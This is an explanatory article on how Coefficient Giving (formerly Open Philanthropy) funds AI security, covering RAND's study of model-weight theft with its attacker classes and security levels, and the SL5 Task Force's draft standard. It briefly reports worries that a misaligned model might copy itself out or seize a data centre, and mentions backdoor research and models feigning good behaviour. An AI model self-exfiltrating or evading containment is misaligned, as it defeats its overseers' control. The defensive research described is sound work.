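# Philanthropic funding of AI security research, talent and standards

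## What safety funders mean by AI security, and how their grants work

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their weights and the places where companies build them from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Foundations and private donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe fund part of this work, including research on preventing model theft, training for security specialists, standards, start-ups and think tanks. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It also funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and it commonly groups both fields under the phrase "AI safety and security".

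### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also need the data and algorithmic improvements behind it. A thief would need only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, the structure of the model before training, which the thief might work out from the weights. The developer can't monitor or restrict the use of a stolen copy, or get it back. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most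 capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

RAND also chose weights because they are easier to guard than the rest of an AI company's secrets. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so staff have a better chance of noticing an unauthorised transfer, and few uses require anyone to read them in full. An engineer can carry an architecture out in memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the harder problem of protecting methods and know-how. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore save a competitor years, and it can leak through a conversation or a conference talk as well as through a network.

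The argument has one plain limit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as some do, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

### Four uses of the word in grants

In its narrowest sense, "security" means protecting a model's weights from theft. This work succeeds if nobody steals a copy, however the model behaves, whereas alignment researchers care about the behaviour. Either effort can succeed while the other fails, so a model that nobody can steal may still pursue goals that nobody gave it. Funding for the two can also be separate. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, on which the funder expected to spend roughly $40 million. They include ways of reading a model's internal workings and experiments on models that feign good behaviour. None is about protecting weights from theft, although Open Philanthropy left room for some projects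 outside the list.

Tampering is a different threat, in which an attacker changes how a system works instead of copying it. Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*, a third-party copy of a grant text, records $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for work of this kind. Gary McGraw's team was to build a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning and analyse the risks in the design of such systems. This work overlaps with alignment research. The 2025 call invited studies of backdoors, hidden behaviours that researchers plant in a model to see whether the usual alignment methods catch or remove them. The same experiment might serve security researchers, who worry that an intruder will plant the behaviour, and alignment researchers, who worry that training will produce it by accident.

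A third group of grants funds work on AI systems as attackers. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $2,937,000 for a team under Percy Liang to develop a cyber benchmark, a set of hacking tasks that measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The benchmark doesn't itself protect anything, but it gives developers and governments some idea of how much harm a model could do if misused. RAND suggests that the protection a model's weights receive may in future depend on such assessments. Unlike alignment research, which studies what a model would try to do, the benchmark measures only its ability to hack.

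Security can also mean national security, the protection of a state. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for uses that include a research centre for China studies and a fund for research on "emerging technology and security priorities", according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Some policy work of this kind directly concerns AI systems. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions support for RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study enforcement mechanisms built into chips and threats to model weights. But a grant for China studies may produce no research on either topic, and neither kind of policy research tries to change a model's goals.

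Some grants fit none of these uses well. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* describes a $6 million grant for software that lets outside researchers examine advanced AI systems without exposing the owner's secrets, so the security is there to support the audit. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* describes $206,464 for subsidised cybersecurity at non-profit organisations. This is clearly a security grant, but the systems it protects need not involve AI.

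### The case for paying

Two Open Philanthropy staff members, Zabel and Muehlhauser, had set out the donors' argument for guarding AI projects by 2019 in a post about security careers, though they stressed that they were not stating an official position. They expected increasingly skilled attacks on leading AI projects by states and others, and they saw two dangers if the attacks succeeded. A malicious or careless actor might steal the technology and be the first to deploy a transformative system. Theft might also intensify a race between AI developers, who would then deploy too quickly to allow enough alignment research and testing.

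The second harm occurs even if the thief is careful, because the theft narrows the leader's margin and leaves it less time for checks. By this argument, security is partly a way to give researchers more time to work on alignment. Zabel and Muehlhauser said this view was common among people who had studied the question for several years. They acknowledged disagreement about the relative size of the risks and did not estimate the probability of either harm.

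AI companies are rich and own what would be stolen, so the harm from theft does not by itself explain why a charity should pay to prevent it. Berger and Oehlsen argue in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that firms have "comparatively weak commercial incentives" to invest in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving (2025), in the announcement of its new name, explained that these incentives are weak because a company is rewarded immediately for advancing its models, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by other people.

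For weight theft this claim is only partly convincing. Weights are expensive to make, and RAND observes that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. But a company does not bear the harm when someone else uses its stolen model in an attack. It would therefore probably buy enough protection to stop criminals and competitors, but not enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND says that discussions of commercial companies often leave out such state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find a similar jump in the burden of protecting know-how. On their five-step scale, adapted from RAND's scale for weights, the lowest two steps match good industry practice and burden a company little, while the top two would probably reshape how it works and might require help from government. So the case for outside money is strongest where the attacker is a state,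 and weakest for routine security that a company would buy anyway.

### Coefficient Giving and its three aims

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history, it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its staff chose the grant recipients, but the money usually came from Tuna and Moskovitz, so many grant records describe grants as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy, its former name.

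Coefficient Giving took its new name on 18 November 2025, as it sought to attract other donors, and turned its programmes into funds that they can join. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes. It reported raising more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this outside money went to global health, so the new name did not by itself change who funded the AI work.

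Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety goes back to 2015. Berger and Oehlsen sort that work into three aims. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and what dangers follow, safeguards are technical and political measures against the worst outcomes, and capacity is the supply of people and institutions. Security work is spread across all three rather than listed separately. Tests of hacking ability fall under visibility. Safeguards include measures against the "unintended proliferation of dangerous AI systems", along with several kinds of alignment research and support for think tanks. Under capacity, My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a third-party notice of a funding call, lists information security among the fields in which the funder wants to build up talent.

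Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding combined in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The post doesn't give a separate total for security, so calculating one requires adding up individual grants.

### How the money travels

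The simplest route is a grant for a named project. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs Technological Risk Mitigation* records $6.8 million over two years for a security company to develop software and analysis. The entry identifies both the recipient and the purpose, though loosely.

The head of the receiving organisation decides how to spend a discretionary gift. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, divided the $10.5 million of October 2023 among the China centre, the research fund, a technology policy training programme and RAND's graduate school. Open Philanthropy does not report how much each received. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the same four uses, in the same words, for a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* shows that Matheny allocated another gift, of $6 million,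 to that centre alone, but the grant page does not identify which studies the centre produced with it.

In a request for proposals, the funder publishes a subject and invites applications. For Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for safety research, applicants first sent 300 words. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, asked promising applicants for plans and a budget, and hoped to decide about two months after the application. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. The Stanford hacking benchmark was funded through an earlier call. Coefficient Giving gives a range of $0.3 million to $3 million for that call, so Liang's team received close to the maximum. Calls are useful to outsiders because the funder explains its reasoning in them at far greater length than on the page for any resulting grant.

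In regranting, a funder pays another organization, which chooses the final recipients. Coefficient Giving cites examples from biosecurity and animal welfare, and a $150 million regranting competition in 2022, but none from AI security. The funder's own records may list only the intermediary.

Coefficient Giving also advises private donors, who give their own money. In October 2025 it was advising over 20 individuals on AI safety and security, and it invited enquiries from anyone ready to give at least $250,000 a year. In an essay appealing for donors, it estimates that it can typically offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends in the field. It explains this partly by noting that Good Ventures declines some promising grants and that many recipients don't want a single donor to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else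 can allow Good Ventures to give another.

### What a grant page shows

A typical Open Philanthropy grant page gives the recipient, the amount and one or two sentences on the grant's purpose, sometimes with the date and the name of the staff member who recommended it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, the communications team drafted the text, the responsible grantmaker approved it, and the recipient sometimes suggested corrections. The pages are agreed descriptions of what the money was meant to do, and those for Pattern Labs, Stanford and RAND contain no itemised budget or results.

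Until September 2016, the organisation wrote at length about most grants, including its reservations. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* records the end of that practice and mentions the staff time it took. The summaries became less detailed and then stopped. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it produced a page for most grants until mid-2025, and newer grants appear as database entries, usually a few months after the award and sometimes in groups. Each fund now keeps its own list, replacing the central database.

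Open Philanthropy said it withheld a few grants from publication because of danger to the recipient, a risk that opponents would use the information, or requests for privacy. Its policy does not indicate whether security grants are more likely than others to be withheld. Advice to private donors is even less likely to become public, because the policy covers only grants from Coefficient Giving's own funds and the donors need not disclose anything.

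Published grants can also be hard to recognise. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence page on its $6.8 million grant to Pattern Labs refers to "advanced and emerging technologies" and mentions neither AI nor model weights. The grant probably paid at least partly for AI security, because one of the company's staff, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study of weight theft. But Open Philanthropy placed it under global catastrophic risks in general, so someone who searched only its AI grants could miss it.

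## The RAND study of model-weight theft and the gifts behind it

From 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND tens of millions of dollars without naming a study, which makes it hard to match the gifts to particular work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, defined five security levels that became the starting point for later written standards.

### The payments

Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND under its AI programme between April 2023 and May 2025. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had discretion over all of them, so the table shows how he allocated the money, according to Open Philanthropy.

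| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | A training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | A training programme and a research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
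| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the first gift, and Open Philanthropy's page for the October gift confirms the first gift's date. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* covers the April 2024 gift, and Good Ventures also lists the May 2025 gift. The $5 million gift appears in Open Philanthropy's grant listings. Its month is inferred from Open Philanthropy's page for the $6 million gift of August 2024, which mentions support given in July.

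Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift partly because of Matheny's earlier work in the White House, at a technology policy centre and at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended at least four of the six gifts, had co-written the 2019 post that warned of state attacks on leading AI projects, so he already cared about the subject of RAND's later study.

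The six gifts total $32 million. A seventh payment, of $10 million in September 2025 for AI evaluation and testing, would bring the total to about $42 million, but the public evidence for it is weaker. It was probably for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A Longterm Wiki entry marked as only partly verified lists $10 million for Canary through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the money raised for Canary at about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. If RAND received the rest, its share was about $21 million, large enough to include a $10 million payment from Open Philanthropy's donors.

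### Who paid for the study

RAND published the final report in May 2024, so only money that arrived before then is likely to have paid for it. Three gifts, totaling $18.5 million, meet that condition. The last, $2.5 million in April 2024, came too late to support much of the research, and RAND had already issued an interim report in 2023. None of the three gift descriptions mentions model weights. The funding statement in RAND (2024) is just as general: "Funding for this work was provided by gifts from RAND supporters."

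The circumstantial evidence points to Open Philanthropy. Matheny controlled the gifts and co-wrote the interim report. He used the gifts to set up a research fund for information on "emerging technology and security priorities", which describes a study of weight theft well. The final report thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Good Ventures was also by far RAND's largest donor in the relevant years. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of American tax filings, records $50.0 million in grants to RAND from 39 funders between 2020 and 2024, including $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024.

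However, other money could have paid for some or all of the work. The study came from RAND's Meselson Center, which deals with biological threats as well as emerging technologies, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND a separate $14 million for biosecurity, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, contributed $1.0 million in 2024, according to Grantable. Gifts from individual donors would not appear in filings by grantmaking organisations.

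In 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed some of the credit by listing threats to model weights among the subjects it had supported RAND and another think tank to study. It most likely meant *Securing AI Model Weights*, but saying that it supported RAND is a weaker claim than saying that it paid for the report.

Open Philanthropy's donors therefore likely paid for at least part of the study, probably through the research fund. The amount is unknown, but it was less than the full $18.5 million, because the same gifts also paid for trainees, graduate students and research on China. The records don't show whether RAND would have found the money elsewhere.

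### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) relied chiefly on interviews with experts, whose number it gives as 32 when describing its method and as 31 in its conclusion. The breakdown adds up to 32: six national security officials, six security specialists from industry, 14 senior employees of frontier developers (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had once worked for such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half worked, or had worked, for the kind of company the study advises. These interviewees knew about defences that outsiders can't see, but they also had reasons to care how much protection RAND would recommend.

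The team supplemented the interviews with academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage. It compiled 38 "attack vectors" from these sources, meaning methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. The team accepted a method if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. It also accepted methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence, which readers therefore cannot check. These were mainly advanced techniques of state agencies.

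| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw unknown to the vendor |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving access |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Entering a prompt that makes the system run code |
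| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Corrupting outside code that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Much of the list has little to do with AI. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a patch came out. A USB cable sold for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The study cites such cases to show that strong protection against one category of attack does nothing about the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed engineer.

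The list covers theft only. It leaves out tampering with training data, for example, because a thief is less likely to need it.

### Five classes of attacker

The attackers range from hobbyists to the most powerful states. Nevo and colleagues grade them by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each class is defined by the attackers' staff, time, money and existing access, and its title is only an illustration.

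| Class | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million |
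| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The budgets and team sizes in the OC3 row are for an outside group. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has far less money and skill but starts with access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because defending against either takes similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. State agencies also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, by RAND's estimate, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

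The team then estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed for every method and class. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. Success means that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't yield them by itself. The team assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences, plus any particular defence the attack was aimed at. It also allowed for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk.

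The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on the team's draft scores, and finally debated those scores at in-person workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore the team's judgement of where expert opinion centred, not a calculated average. The team overruled experts only where evidence plainly contradicted them, as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

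A count of the published scores shows that more capable attackers have many more methods open to them. An amateur scores above 1 on 10 of the 38 methods, a professional opportunist on 15, a crime syndicate or insider on 29, and a standard state operation on 37. The remaining method, military takeover, is open only to OC5, which scores above 80 per cent on 20 of the 38. These figures apply to an average company, not a frontier developer, so they can't be used to estimate the danger to any particular model.

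By the same count, nine methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states. Nevo and colleagues write "eight" in one chapter and "about a dozen" in the summary. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The meaning of a score of 1 is a more serious problem. *Securing AI Model Weights* calls attacks with this score "likely infeasible", yet the score allows a success rate of almost one in five. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The paper acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the danger, but its scores don't account for the number of attempts.

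### What each security level requires

Each security level should stop the matching class of attacker, so SL1 should stop OC1, SL2 should stop OC2, and so on. The team assigned each defence to the level matching the weakest attacker class that scored above 1 for the relevant attack. It then adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts, partly to add back-up defences. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

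SL1 can probably stop amateurs. A company can meet much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider and ordinary commercial security products. It restricts and logs access to sensitive data, requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and encrypts the weights as best it can. "Securing AI Model Weights" advises companies investing at this level against building their own security tools, since they would be more likely to create flaws than to fix them.

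SL2 largely means applying standard security practices everywhere. The company keeps the weights on servers and off employees' devices, monitors the copies on its network, encrypts them whenever they move and logs every sensitive interaction. Outside reviewers examine its defences. These measures should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. They don't address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

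SL3 covers insiders, crime syndicates and industrial spies. Defenders now assume the attacker already has some unexpected access or knows of a flaw they have missed. Authorised staff work with the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive operations can require more than one person's approval. The company also runs an insider threat programme, pays an elite outside team to attack its systems and monitors its whole supply chain, including air conditioners. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so that one failure doesn't expose them.

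SL4 should stop most standard state operations. At this level, software alone is no longer enough at the critical points, so hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit works because the weights are very large, while an ordinary answer to a user is tiny. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the model runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that outsiders can't read. The company also vets its investors, bans unauthorised devices, tries to steal its own weights and maintains four independent layers of security.

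An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which is a weaker claim than that an SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers. Outside production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and strict transfer rules prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Everyone who enters is supervised. The company uses only its own hardware and software or that of extremely reliable suppliers, and it has eight independent layers of security.

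Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and they expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. Some of the necessary technology did not exist. For instance, they proposed a device that would hold the weights and answer queries without releasing them, much as hardware modules guard cryptographic keys. They urged an early start because developing and installing such measures might take five years.

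*Securing AI Model Weights* made eight short-term recommendations, including giving fewer people access to the weights and storing copies in fewer places. According to the report, companies could carry out most of them within about a year, but frontier developers had not yet done so comprehensively.

### One attack, from amateurs to states

Side-channel attacks illustrate how a score becomes a requirement. A working computer gives off traces of what it is doing, such as electromagnetic signals, and a well-equipped spy can sometimes recover secret data from them. Amateurs, professional opportunists and crime syndicates all score 1, meaning at most a 20 per cent chance of success. A standard state operation scores 2 (20 to 40 per cent), and a top-priority one scores 3 (40 to 60 per cent).

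OC4 is the weakest class with a score above 1, so the defence belongs at SL4. The published overview of SL3 contains no measure against leaking signals. At SL4 the company must shield the weights against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that exploit leaked signals, which should be enough against most standard operations. Against a top-priority operation it would need SL5, where it masks the signals with added noise and time delays and makes every query take the same time. Even then, RAND claims only that the system might plausibly hold.

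A company can't reach SL4 by buying the SL4 equipment alone, because shielding the machines would be wasted if an attacker could get in more cheaply another way. Bribery by a crime syndicate scores 4, a 60 to 80 per cent chance, even though the syndicate's budget is one-tenth that of a standard state operation.

### How far the experts agreed

Side channels were also among the methods on which the experts disagreed most. Their views were fairly close on ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but diverged on physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and the abilities of states. They broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, disagreed about some details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

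If the first group is right, much of the spending above SL3 is unnecessary, and if the second is right, SL5 is unattainable. The study doesn't settle which is right. This is awkward for donors because the expert evidence is weakest on attacks by states, where the case for charitable money is strongest.

Experts disagreed about the limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and nearly free of side effects and others considered useless and seriously disruptive. Some insisted that a company could not protect its weights without restricting access to perhaps a few dozen people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. They overwhelmingly agreed on the value of sound, modern security infrastructure and on confidential computing as the next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

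Public data could not have resolved these disputes. The two leaks of leading models that RAND cites, from Meta and the French company Mistral, are far too few to estimate a rate of theft. The record is worse for state attacks, since most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that a count of known breaches would underestimate the threat. The reasoning is sound, but readers have to take the word of people who can't disclose their evidence.

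Their better argument is about cost and doesn't depend on secret information. Analysts often judge an attack by its full price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. A state that has already paid for the tool can reuse it for much less. Any defence that relies on the attack being too expensive will therefore work better against criminals than against intelligence services.

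"Securing AI Model Weights" calls its benchmarks preliminary, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expects to correct them over time. It also leaves open which models need which level, or whether some need protection at all. A company that meets every item on the SL3 list has done what a group of experts thought necessary in 2024, but the study did not test whether that would stop a crime syndicate.

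Several of the people who wrote and checked the study belonged to organisations with the same funder, though this does not show that its conclusions are wrong. Lahav heads Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, which had its own grant from Open Philanthropy. Of the two peer reviewers, one worked at RAND and the other at the Center for a New American Security, which Coefficient Giving also supports.

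### RAND's later security work

In July 2026, RAND published another report on theft, this time of methods and know-how, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, again including Nevo. Limiting outgoing data is very useful against someone copying terabytes, but it does little to protect an idea that can be stated in a sentence.

The link between the gifts and the 2026 report is somewhat closer. In it, RAND thanks the leaders of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. According to Longterm Wiki, that is the new name of the Technology and Security Policy Center, to which Matheny allocated $6 million in August 2024, so Open Philanthropy's money may have helped to pay for the report. The centre also received $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

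RAND's *Canary* considers which models are dangerous enough to need strong protection, a question the 2024 study left open. It describes tests to be run before companies release new systems, and research on biosecurity.

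## From security levels to written standards

RAND's five security levels tell a company which attackers it should be able to stop, but they aren't detailed enough to build a data centre from. Builders need measurements, auditors need something to inspect, and purchasing departments need to know which orders to place years ahead. For example, RAND's 2024 study advised companies at SL4 and above to shield against the signals that leak from working computers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires racks that run the protected models to weaken these signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. An engineer can design a rack to that figure, and an auditor can check it with a transmitter and a receiver.

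### The SL5 Task Force

The group behind this standard, the SL5 Task Force, began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart led it with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. Thiergart had founded the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. She said in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that about 40 people from across the industry were taking part by the end of May.

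*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, IST's page on the project, gives a later figure of about 50 participants in two tracks. In the executive track, decision-makers from AI companies discuss obstacles with national security leaders, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government representatives. In the technical track, researchers and engineers work in groups on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security. Besides a draft standard, the Task Force planned a roadmap, working prototypes and proposals for joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

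The Task Force wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so", rather than operate at it now. Thiergart's staff biography, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three months. SL5 would hamper a company's research, so managers have little reason to accept it before their models are valuable enough to attract a major state operation. But if they start preparing only then, they'll spend years waiting for buildings and chips. The idea is therefore to do the slow preparations in advance and leave the quick ones until later.

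Thiergart doubts that developers could simply copy the government's secret facilities. Many of the developers' technical staff are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and the strict division of information in government programmes would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She bases her account of the workforce on informal contact with the companies, not on published data.

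She also wants defenders to treat AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out or take control of the data centre. She thinks no containment would hold a far superhuman system indefinitely, but that it could provide more time. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technology, likewise describes containment as a way to give researchers longer to find technical solutions to alignment. Zabel and Muehlhauser had made a similar case in 2019 for security against human thieves.

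The Task Force's current legal form is unclear. IST describes it as a project inside a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. But according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, Thiergart is now chief executive of "Security Level 5, an AI Security Tech Lab", which she founded after her time at IST. Simplify's job listing, *Security Level 5*, calls the lab a non-profit. The team has probably left IST or is leaving, but these sources don't establish whether the new body is a charity or a company.

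A company could still receive grants, as Pattern Labs did. Outsiders can learn more about a charity's finances than a private company's, because American charities must publish annual tax filings and private companies need not. Even a charity's filing may not show what a single project cost.

### Filling the blanks in a government catalogue

The Task Force wrote its standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of required security and privacy safeguards, called controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST words many controls generally and leaves blanks for each organisation to complete. An overlay fills in blanks for a particular setting and adds guidance, while the original wording still applies. For instance, one control requires vestibules with interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 overlay specifies every entrance to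 and exit from the rooms that house the SL5 network.

The format saves auditors from learning a new vocabulary, since American agencies and their contractors already use the catalogue, but it doesn't give the SL5 text any official standing. NIST is preparing its own AI overlays, which it describes as an optional starting point. NIST (2026) assumes in an outline that users of those overlays already have its "moderate" set of controls in place. The Task Force's complete overlay will build on a much higher base, Impact Level 6, which is the Defense Department's set of requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

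The first version, 0.1, has 43 controls in ten families, by a count of its headings. Simplify gives a figure of 60 controls, which doesn't match the published text.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only tested and signed software runs beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
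| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Interlocking doors at every entrance |
| Programme management | 1 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | New checks on weight custodians every 13 months |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify security features in chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tests on a sample of chips before acceptance |
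| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that reject unsigned firmware |

For ten of the 43 controls, nearly all of them about suppliers, the added guidance is mainly an instruction to apply an existing NIST publication on supply chains. The Task Force did more original work on the chips and on the network around the weights.

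That network sits inside "Red Zones", rooms built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff may enter unescorted only if they hold the highest of five sensitivity levels, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

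Within a Red Zone, the weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network with tightly controlled links to the surrounding one. Engineers can't write and run code interactively in the enclave. They can experiment in the wider SL5 network, where AI models may also run research code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment. This is meant to let research continue while keeping experimental code away from the weights.

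### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

Version 0.1 covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, because the Task Force wants SL5 to remain possible by 2028 or 2029. This fits RAND's 2024 estimate that developing and installing such measures might take five years. A company can tighten software settings within months but can't easily add continuous shielding to a finished building.

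Decisions about chips must come even earlier. Accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, must keep their memory closed to the host computer, encrypt the traffic between chips and resist physical tampering. A developer must agree these features with its supplier before the chip design goes to the factory. If it waits until chips are on sale, it gets whatever protection other customers wanted.

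Vetting is slow for a different reason. Companies would use a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire and interview people in the two most sensitive levels, but they can consult only the records that the law opens to private employers. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, such vetting has inherent limits, and companies may need classified contracts, shared information or even new legislation to do it adequately. A developer can't count on getting any of these quickly.

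### One control in full

SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is the control closest to the original problem of stolen weights. It requires the organisation to prevent information from leaving without authorisation, and to test this at a frequency the organisation chooses. NIST suggests techniques such as watching for unusual traffic and disconnecting unneeded external links.

The SL5 overlay adds the hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND's study proposed, and places it at the edge of each Weight Enclave. Monitoring continues, but the limit still works if an intruder is already inside undetected.

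A company can set the cap by dividing the size of the weights by the minimum time it wants a theft to take. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and a full copy should take at least a year. Dividing one trillion bytes by 31.5 million seconds gives a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second. If a token of text takes four bytes, the link can carry about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for about 160 people each receiving 50 tokens per second.

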